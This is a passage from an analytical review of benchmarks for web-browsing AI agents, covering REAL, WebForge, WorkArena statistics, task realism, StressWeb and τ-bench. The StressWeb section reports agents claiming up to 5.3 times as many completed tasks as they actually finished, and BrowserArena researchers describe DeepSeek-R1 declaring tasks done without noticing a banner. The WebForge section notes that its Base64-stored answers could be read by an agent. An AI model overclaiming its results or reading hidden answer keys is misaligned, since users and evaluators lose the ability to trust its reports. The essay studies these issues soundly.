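Researchers can install or borrow ServiceNow and EntWorld's systems, but not Amazon or Airbnb. For *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues therefore built working copies of 11 well-known websites, including "Omnizon", which imitates Amazon, and "Staynb", which imitates Airbnb. One of the 112 tasks is to book, for certain dates in December, the last place the user stayed in London and send the landlord a message mentioning the earlier visit.

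The copies are deterministic, so the same actions always have the same result. Prices, availability and the date never change, and some of the content is AI-generated. Each site keeps its state in the browser's storage. When the agent finishes, the grader compares this storage with its initial state and checks for the expected changes, such as a new booking with the right dates. If the task asks for information instead, a language model judges the agent's answer against a rubric.

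Researchers can also cause problems deliberately. In the copy of Uber, for example, they can delay the search for a driver or make it fail, which they couldn't do on the real site. The copies are easier than the real sites in other respects, because the agent is already logged in and never faces a CAPTCHA.

REAL is simulated but has little procedural generation, since developers built its sites and its set of tasks is fixed. D'Oro and colleagues rated ten existing benchmarks and gave REAL no credit for variation, while WorkArena, AndroidWorld and the visual version of WebArena got partial credit. People given three minutes per task completed 96.42% of REAL's tasks. The best of the standard models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, completed 41.07%.

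### Generating the website as well as the task

Building a good copy of a website takes developers a lot of work. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, hand this over to language models as well. Their system takes a field, such as consumer transactions, and one of three difficulty levels. It then generates a task and a small website on which to do it, in four stages:

- **Plan.** One model drafts a task at a high temperature, a setting that makes its output more varied. Another checks the logic and rewrites at least 30% to 50% of the draft. The plan contains the instruction, the pages of the site, the steps of a solution and the answer.
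- **Generate.** An agent looks at real websites in the same field for designs, photographs and data, then writes the pages. They run entirely in the browser, with no server behind them.
- **Refine.** Another agent works through a list of quality rules. It repairs dead links and adds cookie notices, advertising pop-ups and slow loading.
- **Validate.** An agent with access to the solution tries to carry it out in a browser. If it can't reach the expected answer within 50 actions, the system repairs or discards the task.

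No person writes or reviews anything in between, which makes WebForge one of the most fully generated benchmarks of agents on websites.

### Booking a wedding venue

One task shows what the stages contribute. In the first draft, the agent must book the "Grand Estate Gardens" for a wedding in May 2026, on a date that a coloured calendar marks as cheap or medium-priced and a chart shows the white roses in full bloom. The cheap and medium dates run from 15 to 31 May and the roses peak from 12 to 18 May, so any date from 15 to 18 May works. The venue costs $3,500 on those dates, and catering for 80 guests costs $85 each, so the answer is $10,300.

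The second model made the task harder. It changed the prices, added a 10% service fee and had the customer ask for a Saturday if possible. The dates now work out like this:

- Affordable dates: 15 to 31 May
- White roses at their peak: 13 to 19 May
- Both: 15 to 19 May
- Saturdays among them: only 16 May

On that day the venue costs $3,200. Catering for 80 guests at $90 each comes to $7,200, for a subtotal of $10,400. The fee adds $1,040, which gives the final answer of $11,440. The agent also has to report the confirmation code that appears after booking.

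The agent doesn't have to do the calculation, though it looks demanding. Once the agent has entered the date, guests and catering, the booking page shows the total with the fee included. The task therefore tests whether the agent can read two charts, combine the dates and operate a form.

Next, the generating agent produced eight pages and ten images. It drew the two charts with a program so they would show exactly the planned dates. The refining agent added ten more pages because links to a blog and other parts of the site led nowhere. It also replaced a type of error message that can freeze an automated browser. A cookie notice now appears after one second, and an offer to tour the venue pops up after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds, so two runs of the same task can go differently.

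A wrong booking also produces a confirmation code, but a different one. If the agent chooses 15 May, for instance, the last digit changes. An agent therefore can't tell from the code that it has made a mistake, but researchers can tell which mistake it made. To stop agents from looking up the answer, the site stores the codes in Base64, which Yuan and colleagues call encryption. Base64 is a standard encoding that anyone can reverse without a key, so an agent that opened the data file could read the answer.

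The validating agent needed 24 steps, about a third of them for the date. The form read the agent's first entry as a day in the year 516, dropped the venue's price to $0 and showed a total of $7,920. The agent had the correct total, $11,440, to compare with, so it tried other date formats until the price updated. An agent under test doesn't have that number. Yuan and colleagues regard the episode as a realistic test of handling web forms. That is partly fair, but a person choosing the date from a calendar would probably never have this problem. A failure here may reflect how automated browsers type dates more than whether the agent can book a venue.

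### Difficulty and survival in WebForge

WebForge rates each task from 1 to 3 on seven dimensions of difficulty. For the wedding task, the ratings were:

| Dimension | What it measures | Wedding task |
|---|---|---|
| Jump depth | Page changes from start to finish | 3 |
| Jump breadth | Options to consider on one page | 2 |
| Page interaction | Actions on one page, such as form entries | 2 |
| Visual complexity | Need to read charts and images | 3 |
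| Information complexity | How hard the key facts are to find | 2 |
| Reasoning and calculation | Steps of logic or arithmetic | 3 |
| Risk | Actions that the agent can't undo | 2 |

A task belongs to the hardest overall level if at least two dimensions are rated 3 and at least two others are rated 2. The levels distinguish between agents. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, passed 86.4% of tasks at the easiest level, 82.1% at the middle level and 58.0% at the hardest.

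The separate dimensions are harder to interpret because they tend to rise together. The average rank correlation between pairs of dimensions is 0.495, and the correlation between jump depth and reasoning is 0.754. If an agent does badly on tasks with many page changes, the page changes may not be the cause. Only 13 tasks have the highest risk rating, so results for those are very uncertain. The ratings also describe the plan, which can differ from what the finished site requires. For example, the wedding site calculates the total automatically.

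Yuan and colleagues generated 60 tasks for each combination of seven fields and three levels, or 1,260 in all, and 934 (74.1%) passed validation. The pass rate depends on the earlier stages. In a trial on a smaller set, only 59.5% passed without the second planning model, and 51.4% passed when the refining agent was also removed.

Validation removes broken tasks, but it probably also removes some valid ones that were too difficult for the validating agent. It changes the mix of tasks too, since each field started with 180, but 160 remained for finding information and only 115 for consumer transactions. The benchmark therefore has relatively few purchases and bookings, which are the hardest tasks for models to build and, on average, to carry out.

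There were 107 surviving tasks that none of the 14 model configurations tested could do. Some of these must be very hard, but others may have a wrong answer that the validating agent accepted because it was following the planned solution. A person would have to check them to find out, as annotators did for a sample of GTA's answers.

### Many instances, few independent tests

WorkArena's 19,912 instances are a small sample for most purposes, because they come from 33 templates and an agent tends to pass or fail instances of the same template together.

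Suppose a benchmark has T templates with m instances each. Let the between-template variance measure how much the agent's success rate differs from one template to another, and let the within-template variance measure how much results differ among instances of the same template. If the templates are a sample of all the kinds of task we care about, then

variance of the average score ≈ (between-template variance)/T + (within-template variance)/(T × m)

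More instances make m larger, which shrinks the second term but does nothing to the first. Only more templates can shrink both.

The results for GPT-4o show how large the first term can be. It passed 42.7% of WorkArena runs overall. By type of task, it passed 80% for searching the knowledge base, 77.8% for ordering from the catalogue, 62.5% for reading dashboards, 60% for menus, 40% for forms, 10% for sorting lists and 0% for filtering them. Giving each template the average of its type puts the between-template variance at about 0.097 and the within-template variance at about 0.148. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance of the average, would then be as follows:

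| | If every run were independent | With the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 33 templates, 10 runs each | 2.7 points | 5.8 points |
| 33 templates, all 19,912 instances | 0.35 points | 5.4 points |
| 330 templates, 1 run each | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |

Running all 19,912 instances instead of 330 would take 60 times as much work and improve the estimate by less than half a point. Spreading the same 330 runs over 330 different templates would halve the error. All of WorkArena's instances together give an estimate about as precise as 83 unrelated tasks would. That figure is probably too high, since templates of the same type also differ from each other.

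Researchers don't run every instance. Drouin and colleagues used ten per template, or 330 runs, as did *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026). Drouin and colleagues give a standard error of 1.5 points for GPT-4o, well below the 5.8 in the table. Their resampling method apparently keeps the 33 templates fixed. The smaller error is right for measuring how well GPT-4o does these 33 tasks, but it understates the uncertainty about how well it does office work in ServiceNow generally.

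WebArena loses much less in this way because it has more templates and fewer instances of each. If its templates were as uneven as WorkArena's, its 812 tasks would be equivalent to about 420 unrelated ones. The number may be higher, since instances of the same template can be as different as copying one project and copying all of Facebook's projects.

Comparing two agents on the same templates is easier than estimating either one's success rate, because a hard template lowers both scores. GPT-4o scored 41.8% on WorkArena with screenshots and 42.7% without them. The standard error of that 0.9-point gap is roughly 3 points, about half the standard error of either score. This includes both chance variation between runs and variation in the gap across task types. The gap is therefore far too small to show which version is better.

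To account for the grouping, D'Oro and colleagues recommend averaging the results within each app, then repeatedly drawing random samples of templates, of instances within those templates and of runs within those instances, to see how much the overall average changes. They found that error margins calculated without accounting for the grouping can miss the true value more than half the time. Their DigiWorld has over 3.2 million configurations but only 387 templates, in 15 apps.

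WebForge gives every task its own plan and website instead of reusing templates. But the same few models built all 934 sites, probably in similar ways. An agent that can't operate the date box on the wedding site will probably fail on any other site with the same kind of box.

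## Whether generated tasks resemble the work people do

Adding templates makes a score more precise, but this helps little if the tasks are unrelated to the work people do. People who defend a benchmark on this point usually call its tasks "realistic", which can mean three different things.

A task is realistic if somebody would ask for it. A set of tasks is representative if common requests turn up often and rare ones rarely. A task is hard if agents tend to fail it. Sorting a list in ServiceNow is realistic, but a benchmark of nothing but list-sorting would not be representative of anyone's job. Adding up the prices of twenty unrelated products from twenty web pages might be hard for an agent, but it is unrealistic because nobody wants the total.

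Difficulty is the easiest of these to measure, because researchers only have to run some agents, so they often use it to choose which tasks to keep. *ClawGym* (2026) generates tasks for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source program that edits files and runs commands for its user. *ClawGym* ran every candidate task four times with a strong agent and four times with a smaller one. It dropped tasks that were too hard for the strong agent or easy for the smaller one, and kept those on which the strong agent did better. The 200 tasks in the final benchmark should therefore show differences between agents well. But this procedure removes any task that every agent can do, even if many people ask for it.

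### How realistic people found GTA's tasks

The human ratings of GTA show how far these properties can come apart. Huang and colleagues had their three annotators, who all had a background in computer science, rate the 20 tasks from each set on three other qualities as well as realism, always from 1 to 3:

| | GTA | WebDS | AgentTrek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 2.35 | 1.90 | 1.23 |
| Realism | 1.53 | 1.68 | 1.98 |
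| Utility | 2.03 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Overall quality | 1.82 | 1.77 | 1.73 |

GTA's tasks scored as the most complex and least realistic, and AgentTrek's as the least complex and most realistic. Raters did not find the more complex tasks more useful, since the utility scores are almost identical.

Some of these gaps could be due to chance, because there are so few tasks and agreement between raters is only 0.3. If the average rating varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.6, which is plausible on a three-point scale, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 20 tasks is 0.6 × √(2/20), or about 0.19. The complexity gap between GTA and AgentTrek is nearly six times that, so it is surely real. The realism gap of 0.45 is a little over twice the standard error, so it is probably real. The 0.15 gap between GTA and WebDS could easily be noise.

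Huang and colleagues suggest that questions built from a graph may not always reflect what users naturally want. A fan might well compare two pitchers' strikeouts, but GTA's question about Derek Hill and Caleb Ferguson compares a batter's strikeouts, which are failures, with a pitcher's, which are successes. The question needs evidence from two pages and has an answer that a grader can check. GTA's four checks cover only those properties, not whether anyone would want to know the answer.

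The question can still test navigation, because an agent has to find two players' pages whether or not the comparison makes sense. A block test can likewise pick out good workers though no employer cares about blocks. But this defence gives up the claim that the task resembles work, so it requires separate evidence that the score predicts something. Scoring odd questions can also penalise good judgement. An agent that pointed out that the two totals measure different things would be more helpful to a real user than one that just reported the larger number, but it might not get the mark.

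### What people ask browser agents to do

GTA also has no tasks that involve logging in, filling in forms or making purchases. Huang and colleagues kept their crawler away from private accounts and transactions for ethical and security reasons, and they chose to concentrate on finding information. Both decisions are reasonable for research, but they mean that a high GTA score is not evidence that an agent can complete a purchase.

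People do ask agents for such things. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. They took a random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent between July and October 2025 and had all their requests to it classified. These were the largest categories:

| Category | Share of requests |
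|---|---|
| Courses | 13% |
| Shopping for goods | 9% |
| Research | 8% |
| Document and form editing | 8% |
| Account management | 7% |
| Social media and messaging | 7% |

Account management includes registering, logging in and changing settings, so it falls almost entirely outside GTA. Shopping falls partly inside, because it includes searching for products as well as putting them in a cart and paying. Five websites accounted for 97% of the music requests but only 28% of the account management requests, so a generator that works on a handful of sites could cover music well and still miss most account management.

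These shares come from one product in its first months, and most of the researchers worked for Perplexity. The earliest users strongly influenced the results because they made nine times as many agent requests on average as people who joined after the general release. Requests also shifted over time from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that most of the evidence about use comes from American platforms. People mainly ask for what they expect an agent can do, so records of use tend to miss work they would give to a more capable one.

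### Measuring the distribution gap

With shares like these, researchers can put a number on the distribution gap. Let p be the share of a category in real use and q its share in the benchmark. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

The distance between the benchmark's mix of task categories and the mix in real use runs from 0, when the mixes are identical, to 1, when they have no category in common. At a distance of 0.3, 30% of the benchmark's tasks would have to move to another category to match real use.

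*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculated this distance between several benchmarks and 76,155 sessions in which people used OpenClaw. The distance was 0.798 for WorkArena, whose tasks come from templates, and 0.804 for SWE-bench, which collects real programming issues. It was 1.000 for both WebArena and OSWorld, and 0.271 for RealClawBench itself, whose tasks the researchers reconstructed from a sample of those sessions.

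The distance of 1.000 depends on the categories, which Lv and colleagues designed for OpenClaw. Its users mostly want help with code, files and commands, and no WebArena task fits any category they need. Lv and colleagues say this doesn't make such tasks unrealistic. Somebody who wants an agent to return a pair of shoes would find WebArena much closer to their needs than RealClawBench. A distribution gap is measured against a particular group's requests, so the same benchmark can have a small gap for one group and a large one for another.

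### Which occupations the benchmarks cover

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks (72,342 tasks in total) with what people do for a living, rather than with what they already give to agents. They used a US government database of 1,016 occupations and had a language model match a sample of each benchmark's tasks to fields of work and to skills. Human annotators agreed with about 90% of the matches in a sample of 90 tasks.

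The benchmarks are mostly about computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American jobs. Management is an estimated 88% digital, so agents could in principle do much of it, but it accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is an estimated 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%. Many tasks involve the skills of getting information or working with computers, but few involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

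Having more tasks doesn't fix this:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Fields of work covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 16,833 | 26.1% | 22.0% |
| WebShop | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| WebArena | 812 | 39.1% | 43.9% |
| GDPval | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |

GDPval, which has human-written tasks, is the smallest of the four benchmarks but covers the most fields. WorkArena has over seventy times as many tasks but covers about half as many fields, which is expected because its tasks come from 33 templates. Coverage is a lenient measure because a field counts even if only one task matches it.

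Wang and colleagues think the pattern exists because researchers build benchmarks where tasks are easy to write down and results are easy to check, as they are in programming. Generators probably strengthen this tendency, since code must be able to check the results of the tasks they produce. Wang and colleagues also describe many synthesized benchmarks as capturing only simplified fragments of work, and recommend basing generated tasks on realistic combinations of fields and skills.

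Employment may not be the right yardstick, however. A company that wants an agent for its programmers doesn't need a benchmark that covers legal work. People in digital technology made 30% of the agent requests in the Comet data, far above their share of jobs, so a benchmark that favours computing tasks may reflect current use better than it reflects the labour market. A benchmark could also weight tasks by value instead of by the number of workers or requests. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an office benchmark that weights each task by the time it takes a person or by an estimate of its price.

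### How people phrase requests

Real requests also differ from benchmark instructions. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let people set their own tasks on a remote computer and compare two anonymous agents, mainly to rank the agents. The users' instructions averaged about 17 words, shorter than those in OSWorld, WebArena and WebVoyager. They also covered a wider range of subjects and more often had no single right answer.

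The researchers also describe the requests as more ambiguous, because their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, was nearly twice as high. This is weak evidence, since the version they used scores each word separately and a high value may just mean that people used rarer words. The finding about open-ended tasks is more relevant, but the researchers chart the number of such tasks rather than the share, so some of the difference could come from the arena having more tasks. The users were also not an ordinary sample, as 821 of the 1,058 were paid participants who had to come up with something for an agent to do.

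Still, the direction is expected, because benchmark builders remove vagueness on purpose. GTA's third check throws out any question that lacks a date or name it needs, and WebArena-style graders need an expected result for every instance. Real users often leave such details out, and a competent assistant works them out or asks. A benchmark without vague requests can't show whether an agent does either.

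### How people and agents do the work

Even when people really do a task, an agent may do it differently. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the later occupational study, compared people and agents directly in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* They gave 16 tasks, such as analysing stock data and designing a company's web page, to hired professionals and four agent setups. They recorded 48 human attempts and 64 agent attempts, then used a language model to break each recording into steps.

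When their work was divided into broad steps, the people and the agents shared 83.0% of the steps, almost always in the same order. But the people used graphical applications such as Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents wrote code for nearly everything, with a program-use rate of 93.8%. When the work was divided more finely, the agents' steps matched 34.9% of the human steps that involved programming and 7.1% of those that didn't.

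A benchmark that makes the agent click through every page may understate what the agent can do, because it may test a method the agent would avoid in practice. If the benchmark allows code, however, the agent may pass without showing that it could manage software that has to be operated by hand.

The professionals also did things nobody had asked for. Two of the three who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all the agents' pages worked only on laptops. A client would probably notice the difference, but a generated benchmark can only check requirements that somebody has written down. The agents were from 2025 and newer ones may do better here, but this limit on benchmarks remains.

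Some automated work starts without a user's instruction. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 automations published on n8n, a platform for linking apps and services. One of them, which never opens a browser, checks a Gmail inbox on its own every 15 minutes. A language model sorts each new message into a category such as high priority or billing, drafts a suitable reply and leaves it in the thread for the user to review.

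The model was mainly used to write text in 31.12% of these automations, to extract information in 18.34%, and to plan or act as an agent in 16.64%. So in roughly five out of six, the model does one fairly narrow task within a process that someone laid out in advance. Benchmarks in which an agent finds its own way through a website provide little evidence about that kind of work. The n8n collection is also biased, since it consists of templates that people chose to share. It doesn't record how often they are run, so some might be running in thousands of companies while others have never been used outside their authors' accounts.

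### Who comes up with the tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to the desktop benchmark OSWorld, was designed to include long tasks from real professional life. One of its 108 tasks is an expense claim that requires the agent to find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and look up an employee's details in an old report. The typical task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

The team tried having a language model propose tasks, but the proposals repeatedly had unrealistic input files, shallow workflows that joined unrelated operations, and scoring that could be exploited because it didn't allow for other valid solutions. The team therefore used the proposals only as a source of ideas. It was reporting its experience, not an experiment, and didn't count how many proposals had each fault. A better model or stricter filtering might change the results. The second fault also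 seems to appear in GTA's question about the combined price of two football shoes.

Even among handwritten tasks, about 90% of the final set came from a small group of trained annotators rather than practitioners. The annotators learned each field by watching YouTube tutorials, reading documentation and trying out the software. They took ideas from Reddit, tutorials and their own jobs, and a second annotator checked every draft. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to do often. Questionnaires were cheap, but few answers were usable because respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and seldom supplied missing details afterwards.

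Most of OSWorld 2.0 therefore reflects what careful outsiders believe professionals do. That may be good enough for an expense claim, which most office workers have filled in. It is riskier for engineering or music production, where an outsider may not know which steps professionals skip or which results they would reject. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends involving experts in defining the tasks and what counts as acceptable work. The team also chose the mix of tasks. Research, education and creative production make up over 40% of the benchmark, and 30 of the 108 tasks involve editing images, video, audio or 3D models, surely a larger share than in most people's work.

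The team also noticed that companies rarely publish their real workflows, because these contain sensitive data, so public material leans towards introductory tutorials. A tutorial is good evidence that somebody wants to do a task, but most tutorials are for beginners, and people rarely need one for the work they do every day. AgentTrek's tasks, which come from tutorials, can therefore be rated highly realistic without representing people's daily work.

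### Collecting tasks from real users

Instead of generating tasks, researchers can collect them from people who needed them done, but this also changes the mix of tasks. *BrowserArena* (2025) paid people to submit web tasks and told them to avoid anything that a search page or a chatbot could answer. This kept the tasks interesting but removed easy requests that people may make all the time.

Lv and colleagues started with 76,155 unstaged sessions. Cleaning reduced these to 40,713 and a quality filter to 6,995, of which 5,260 could be scored automatically. The final benchmark has 281 tasks. The team drew its sample from the cleaned sessions, before the quality filter, so that the filter couldn't change the target mix. On the measures they checked, such as task type and number of tool calls, the final set stayed close to the original pool.

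Those measures miss some differences between tasks. The team excluded tasks that required subjective or aesthetic judgement or relied on private services it couldn't imitate. A request to make a report look more professional may have the same type and number of tool calls as a request to correct its figures, but a script can check only the second. *K-Bench* (2026), which draws on requests to scientific agents, instead keeps the full mix of requests and has judges score the results, so its scores depend on the quality of the judging.

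The tasks also depend on where the users work. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) has 852 tasks from real workplace sessions, but all the sessions took place at one AI start-up over three months. Product and engineering staff are the largest groups. A hospital or a town council would have produced a very different set of tasks.

Basing generated tasks on requests collected from people can make them somewhat more realistic. For *ScaleWoB* (2026), volunteers described everyday things they would like an agent to do on their phones, and the researchers filtered these and rewrote them as synthetic tasks. Each task therefore starts from something a person wanted, but the mix of tasks still depends on who volunteered and which requests passed the filter. *SQBench* (2026) is unusually explicit about this limit, describing its 220 tasks as abstractions of work patterns and not as a statistically representative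 sample of occupations or organisations.

### Correcting the mix by reweighting

A wrong mix doesn't have to ruin a benchmark. If it contains every type of task, one can calculate the success rate for each type and combine the rates in their real proportions:

real success rate = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

Here p is a task type's share of real use and s is the agent's success rate on that type. Lv and colleagues define a score of this kind for RealClawBench, alongside the plain average.

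A hypothetical benchmark has 100 tasks, with 60 on research, 30 on shopping and 10 on editing documents. In the Comet data, these three types made up 8%, 9% and 8% of requests, or 32%, 36% and 32% of the three types' combined total. The success rates of the two agents below are also hypothetical.

| | Benchmark mix | Real mix | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 60% | 32% | 90% | 75% |
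| Shopping | 30% | 36% | 70% | 70% |
| Document editing | 10% | 32% | 40% | 70% |
| **Score with benchmark mix** | | | **79.0%** | **73.0%** |
| **Score with real mix** | | | **66.8%** | **71.6%** |

Reweighting alone turns Agent A's six-point lead on the benchmark into a deficit of almost five points. The distance between the two task mixes is only 0.28, about the same as the distance between RealClawBench and the sessions it came from. This also happens with real results. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), which compares methods for finding the right skill for an agent to use, reports that changing the weights of two task groups changed which method came first.

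Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it gives a lot of weight to types with few tasks. Agent A's standard error rises from about 3.8 points to 5.9, mostly because the ten document tasks now count for nearly a third of the score. More document tasks would solve that, and an advantage of generated benchmarks is that the generator can easily produce them, so a type's share of the benchmark hardly matters as long as the type is present.

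If a task type is absent, the calculation can't be completed because that type has no measured success rate. The three types in the example cover only 25% of the requests in the Comet data. Over all requests, agent A's known successes come to 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.7 + 0.08 × 0.4, or 16.7%. The other 75% could all fail or all succeed, so its real success rate is between 16.7% and 91.7%. Agent B's is between 17.9% and 92.9%, and changing the weights can't narrow either range.

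The range is always as wide as the missing share. A benchmark that leaves out 5% of the work can still give a useful estimate, at least if mistakes in that 5% are no worse than others. When the gap is larger, it is risky to assume that the agent does equally well on the missing types of task, because the reason they are missing may also make them harder for the agent. WebForge's purchases and bookings, for example, were hard both to generate and to carry out. An estimate that ignores such tasks will probably be too high.

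A missing type of task can also go unnoticed because the benchmark has a category with the same label. GTA's questions about shops only involve reading product pages, while the 9% of real requests that concern shopping include managing orders and paying for them. Applying an agent's success rate on GTA's questions to that whole 9% would seem to cover shopping but would leave out every purchase.

Huang and colleagues note that other benchmarks, such as WebArena, already cover forms and checkouts, but success rates from those benchmarks shouldn't be used to fill the gaps in GTA. Benchmarks differ in how strictly they are graded and in what counts as one task, so *Work Agents* warns against comparing their scores directly.

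## Whether simulated websites and users behave like real ones

A benchmark can have exactly the right tasks and still mislead if its website, or the customer in it, behaves unlike a real one.

### What generated websites lack

Language models write WebForge's sites from start to finish. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that these sites differ from live ones in three ways. The pages have no server behind them, so nothing the agent does reaches a real database. The layouts come from a model instead of a design team. The sites are also small, with tens or hundreds of products where a real shop might have millions.

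The lack of a server is probably the most important difference between WebForge sites and real ones. A WebForge site can imitate a login or a checkout inside the browser, but it can't reproduce flight prices that change by the second or a document that several people are editing. In the wedding task, 16 May stays free from when the agent reads the calendar until it presses the button. On a live site, another couple could book the date in between, and the agent would have to notice and choose again.

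The small scale makes the wedding task easier too. The search results list five venues, but only the right one has its own page. The other four lead to a notice that the content is unavailable, with a button back to the search. An agent therefore can't book the wrong venue, which would be an easy mistake to make on a real site.

Some repairs also make the simulated sites less like real ones. Replacing the browser's built-in error boxes was reasonable, since they might have made the wedding task impossible. But an agent that freezes at such a box will still freeze on any live site that uses one, and the benchmark no longer detects this failure.

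Yuan and colleagues argue that WebForge results carry over to real websites because, on an independent set of 100 hard browsing tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scores above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both score above GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro also scores above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on WebForge, but there they tested GPT-5.2, not GPT-5. The two rankings therefore share only one pair of models, and they would agree on its order half the time by chance.

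### What goes wrong on the open web

For *BrowserArena*, 98 people submitted 109 usable tasks, and two agents with different models attempted each one on the live web. Each task's submitter voted for the better attempt and marked each step as right or wrong, with an explanation. The researchers then used language models to group these comments into recurring problems. One grouping method found captchas or similar checks in 15 of 218 sets of comments. Another, with a broader category that included rate limits, counted 29 cases of a site blocking an agent.

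The team studied three of the problems further, using larger sets of tasks and five models from 2025. The first problem was captchas, the puzzles that sites use to block automated visitors. Expedia reliably showed one to the test system, so the researchers prepared 220 tasks on that site. They recorded what each model tried after the captcha appeared but not how many tasks it finished, so the follow-up doesn't show how much captchas lower the success rate.

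The second problem was pop-up banners. The BBC's website reliably shows visitors a privacy notice, and the researchers ran 80 tasks there. A language model judged from the records whether the agent had noticed the banner and closed it:

| Model | Noticed the banner | Closed it, if noticed | Declared the task done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.75% | 17.72% | 3.75% |
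| o4-mini | 91.25% | 17.81% | 23.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.75% | 4.65% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | – | 53.75% |

DeepSeek-R1 was the only model that couldn't see screenshots. It worked from a list of the page's elements, and a banner that covers the headlines on screen doesn't necessarily remove them from that list. The researchers conclude that R1 misled users by declaring tasks done without noticing the banner, but it may have read the headlines and answered correctly. The follow-up counted declarations of success without checking the answers, so we can't tell whether its answers were correct. R1 did, however, come first in the users' votes on the original 109 tasks.

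The third problem was direct navigation, where an agent goes straight to a web address instead of searching first and ends up on a site that is hard to use. The follow-up gave the five models 100 trivia questions each. Of the 500 attempts, only one went straight to a site, Wikipedia, and nine answered without looking anything up. But trivia gives an agent little reason to prefer a particular site, so the result might be quite different for shopping or travel.

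### Disturbing a simulated site on purpose

User comments can show that pop-ups cause trouble, but not how much of an agent's failure is due to them. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving agents the same tasks with and without a disturbance. A language-model system built its ten websites from written descriptions of the tasks, and people checked the results and made small corrections. The 149 tasks include shopping, email and restaurant booking.

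Eight models attempted every task on the clean site and under six disturbances. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a field correctly, so it gives credit for unfinished tasks. These are the averages over the eight models:

| Condition | Change to the site | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 54% |
| Noise | Hidden and decoy elements in the page's code | 50% |
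| Failure | Clicks and text entries fail 35% of the time | 46% |
| Chaos | Resized, rotated and shifted elements | 46% |
| Pop-up | Windows that interrupt the task | 43% |
| Double click, announced | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page gives notice | 31% |
| Double click, unannounced | The same, without notice | 26% |

Graduate students passed every checkpoint in every condition, usually with 7 to 10 actions per task. The disturbances clearly didn't make the tasks impossible.

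Still, the biggest drops come from requiring double clicks, which few websites do apart from file managers and similar tools. The limit of 100 actions per task probably also explains part of the drop. With unannounced double clicks, the models averaged between 82 and 98 actions, so many attempts must have reached the limit. A 35% failure rate for clicks is also far higher than most visitors to a real site would tolerate. Pop-ups, however, are very common on real sites, and they lowered the agents' scores by 11 points.

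The gap in agents' performance between a clean simulation and the live web depends on how often each disturbance occurs and how much it lowers performance. BrowserArena gives a rough idea of the frequency, and StressWeb gives a rough idea of the effect. Their results can't simply be multiplied, because the tasks and scores differ, but together they are a good reason to include pop-ups in simulated sites, as WebForge does.

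Bai and colleagues also compared the number of tasks agents reported finishing with the number they actually finished. Agents overclaimed even on the clean sites, and they overclaimed more under the disturbances. In the worst condition, they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. Someone who had tested an agent only on clean sites would trust its reports too much.

### Why live websites are not simply better

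Live websites also change over time, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Yuan and colleagues cite a finding that nearly half the tasks in Mind2Web, a 2023 collection from 137 real websites, were out of date within two years. According to *BrowserArena*, WebVoyager's builders expected the answers to only 22.3% of its tasks to stay the same in the short term.

An agent may also fail on a live website for reasons unrelated to its ability. Expedia's captchas blocked the BrowserArena team's system, though the researchers note that another system might not trigger them. A failed booking there reflects the set-up and Expedia's policy towards automated visitors, so it is very weak evidence that the model couldn't have found the right flight.

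A simulated site leaves out failures such as being blocked by a captcha. These failures should count in the score if the claim is that a particular product will book a customer's trip. But then the test has to use that product's own set-up, because an agent working in the customer's logged-in browser may face fewer captchas than one running on a research server.

### How a simulated customer takes part in a test

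Many office tasks involve another person as well as software. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, following an instruction that the agent doesn't see. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If there is no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat. The agent has the shop's policies and tools for reading and changing the order database.

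The test runs as a loop:

1. The simulated customer writes a message.
2. The agent looks things up or changes an order with its tools, then replies.
3. The customer answers, and the two continue until the customer ends the conversation.
4. A script compares the final database with the one correct outcome. It also searches the agent's messages for any information that the customer needed.

The agent passes only if both checks succeed. The instruction is the same in every run, but the model writes new lines for the customer each time. If those lines leave out the condition about the keyboard, an agent that does exactly what the customer asks can still leave the database in the wrong state and fail.

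### People in place of the simulator

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people living in the United States play the customers in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. (This is Xuhui Zhou of Carnegie Mellon University, not the Zhou who led WebArena.) The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 different language models as the customer. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

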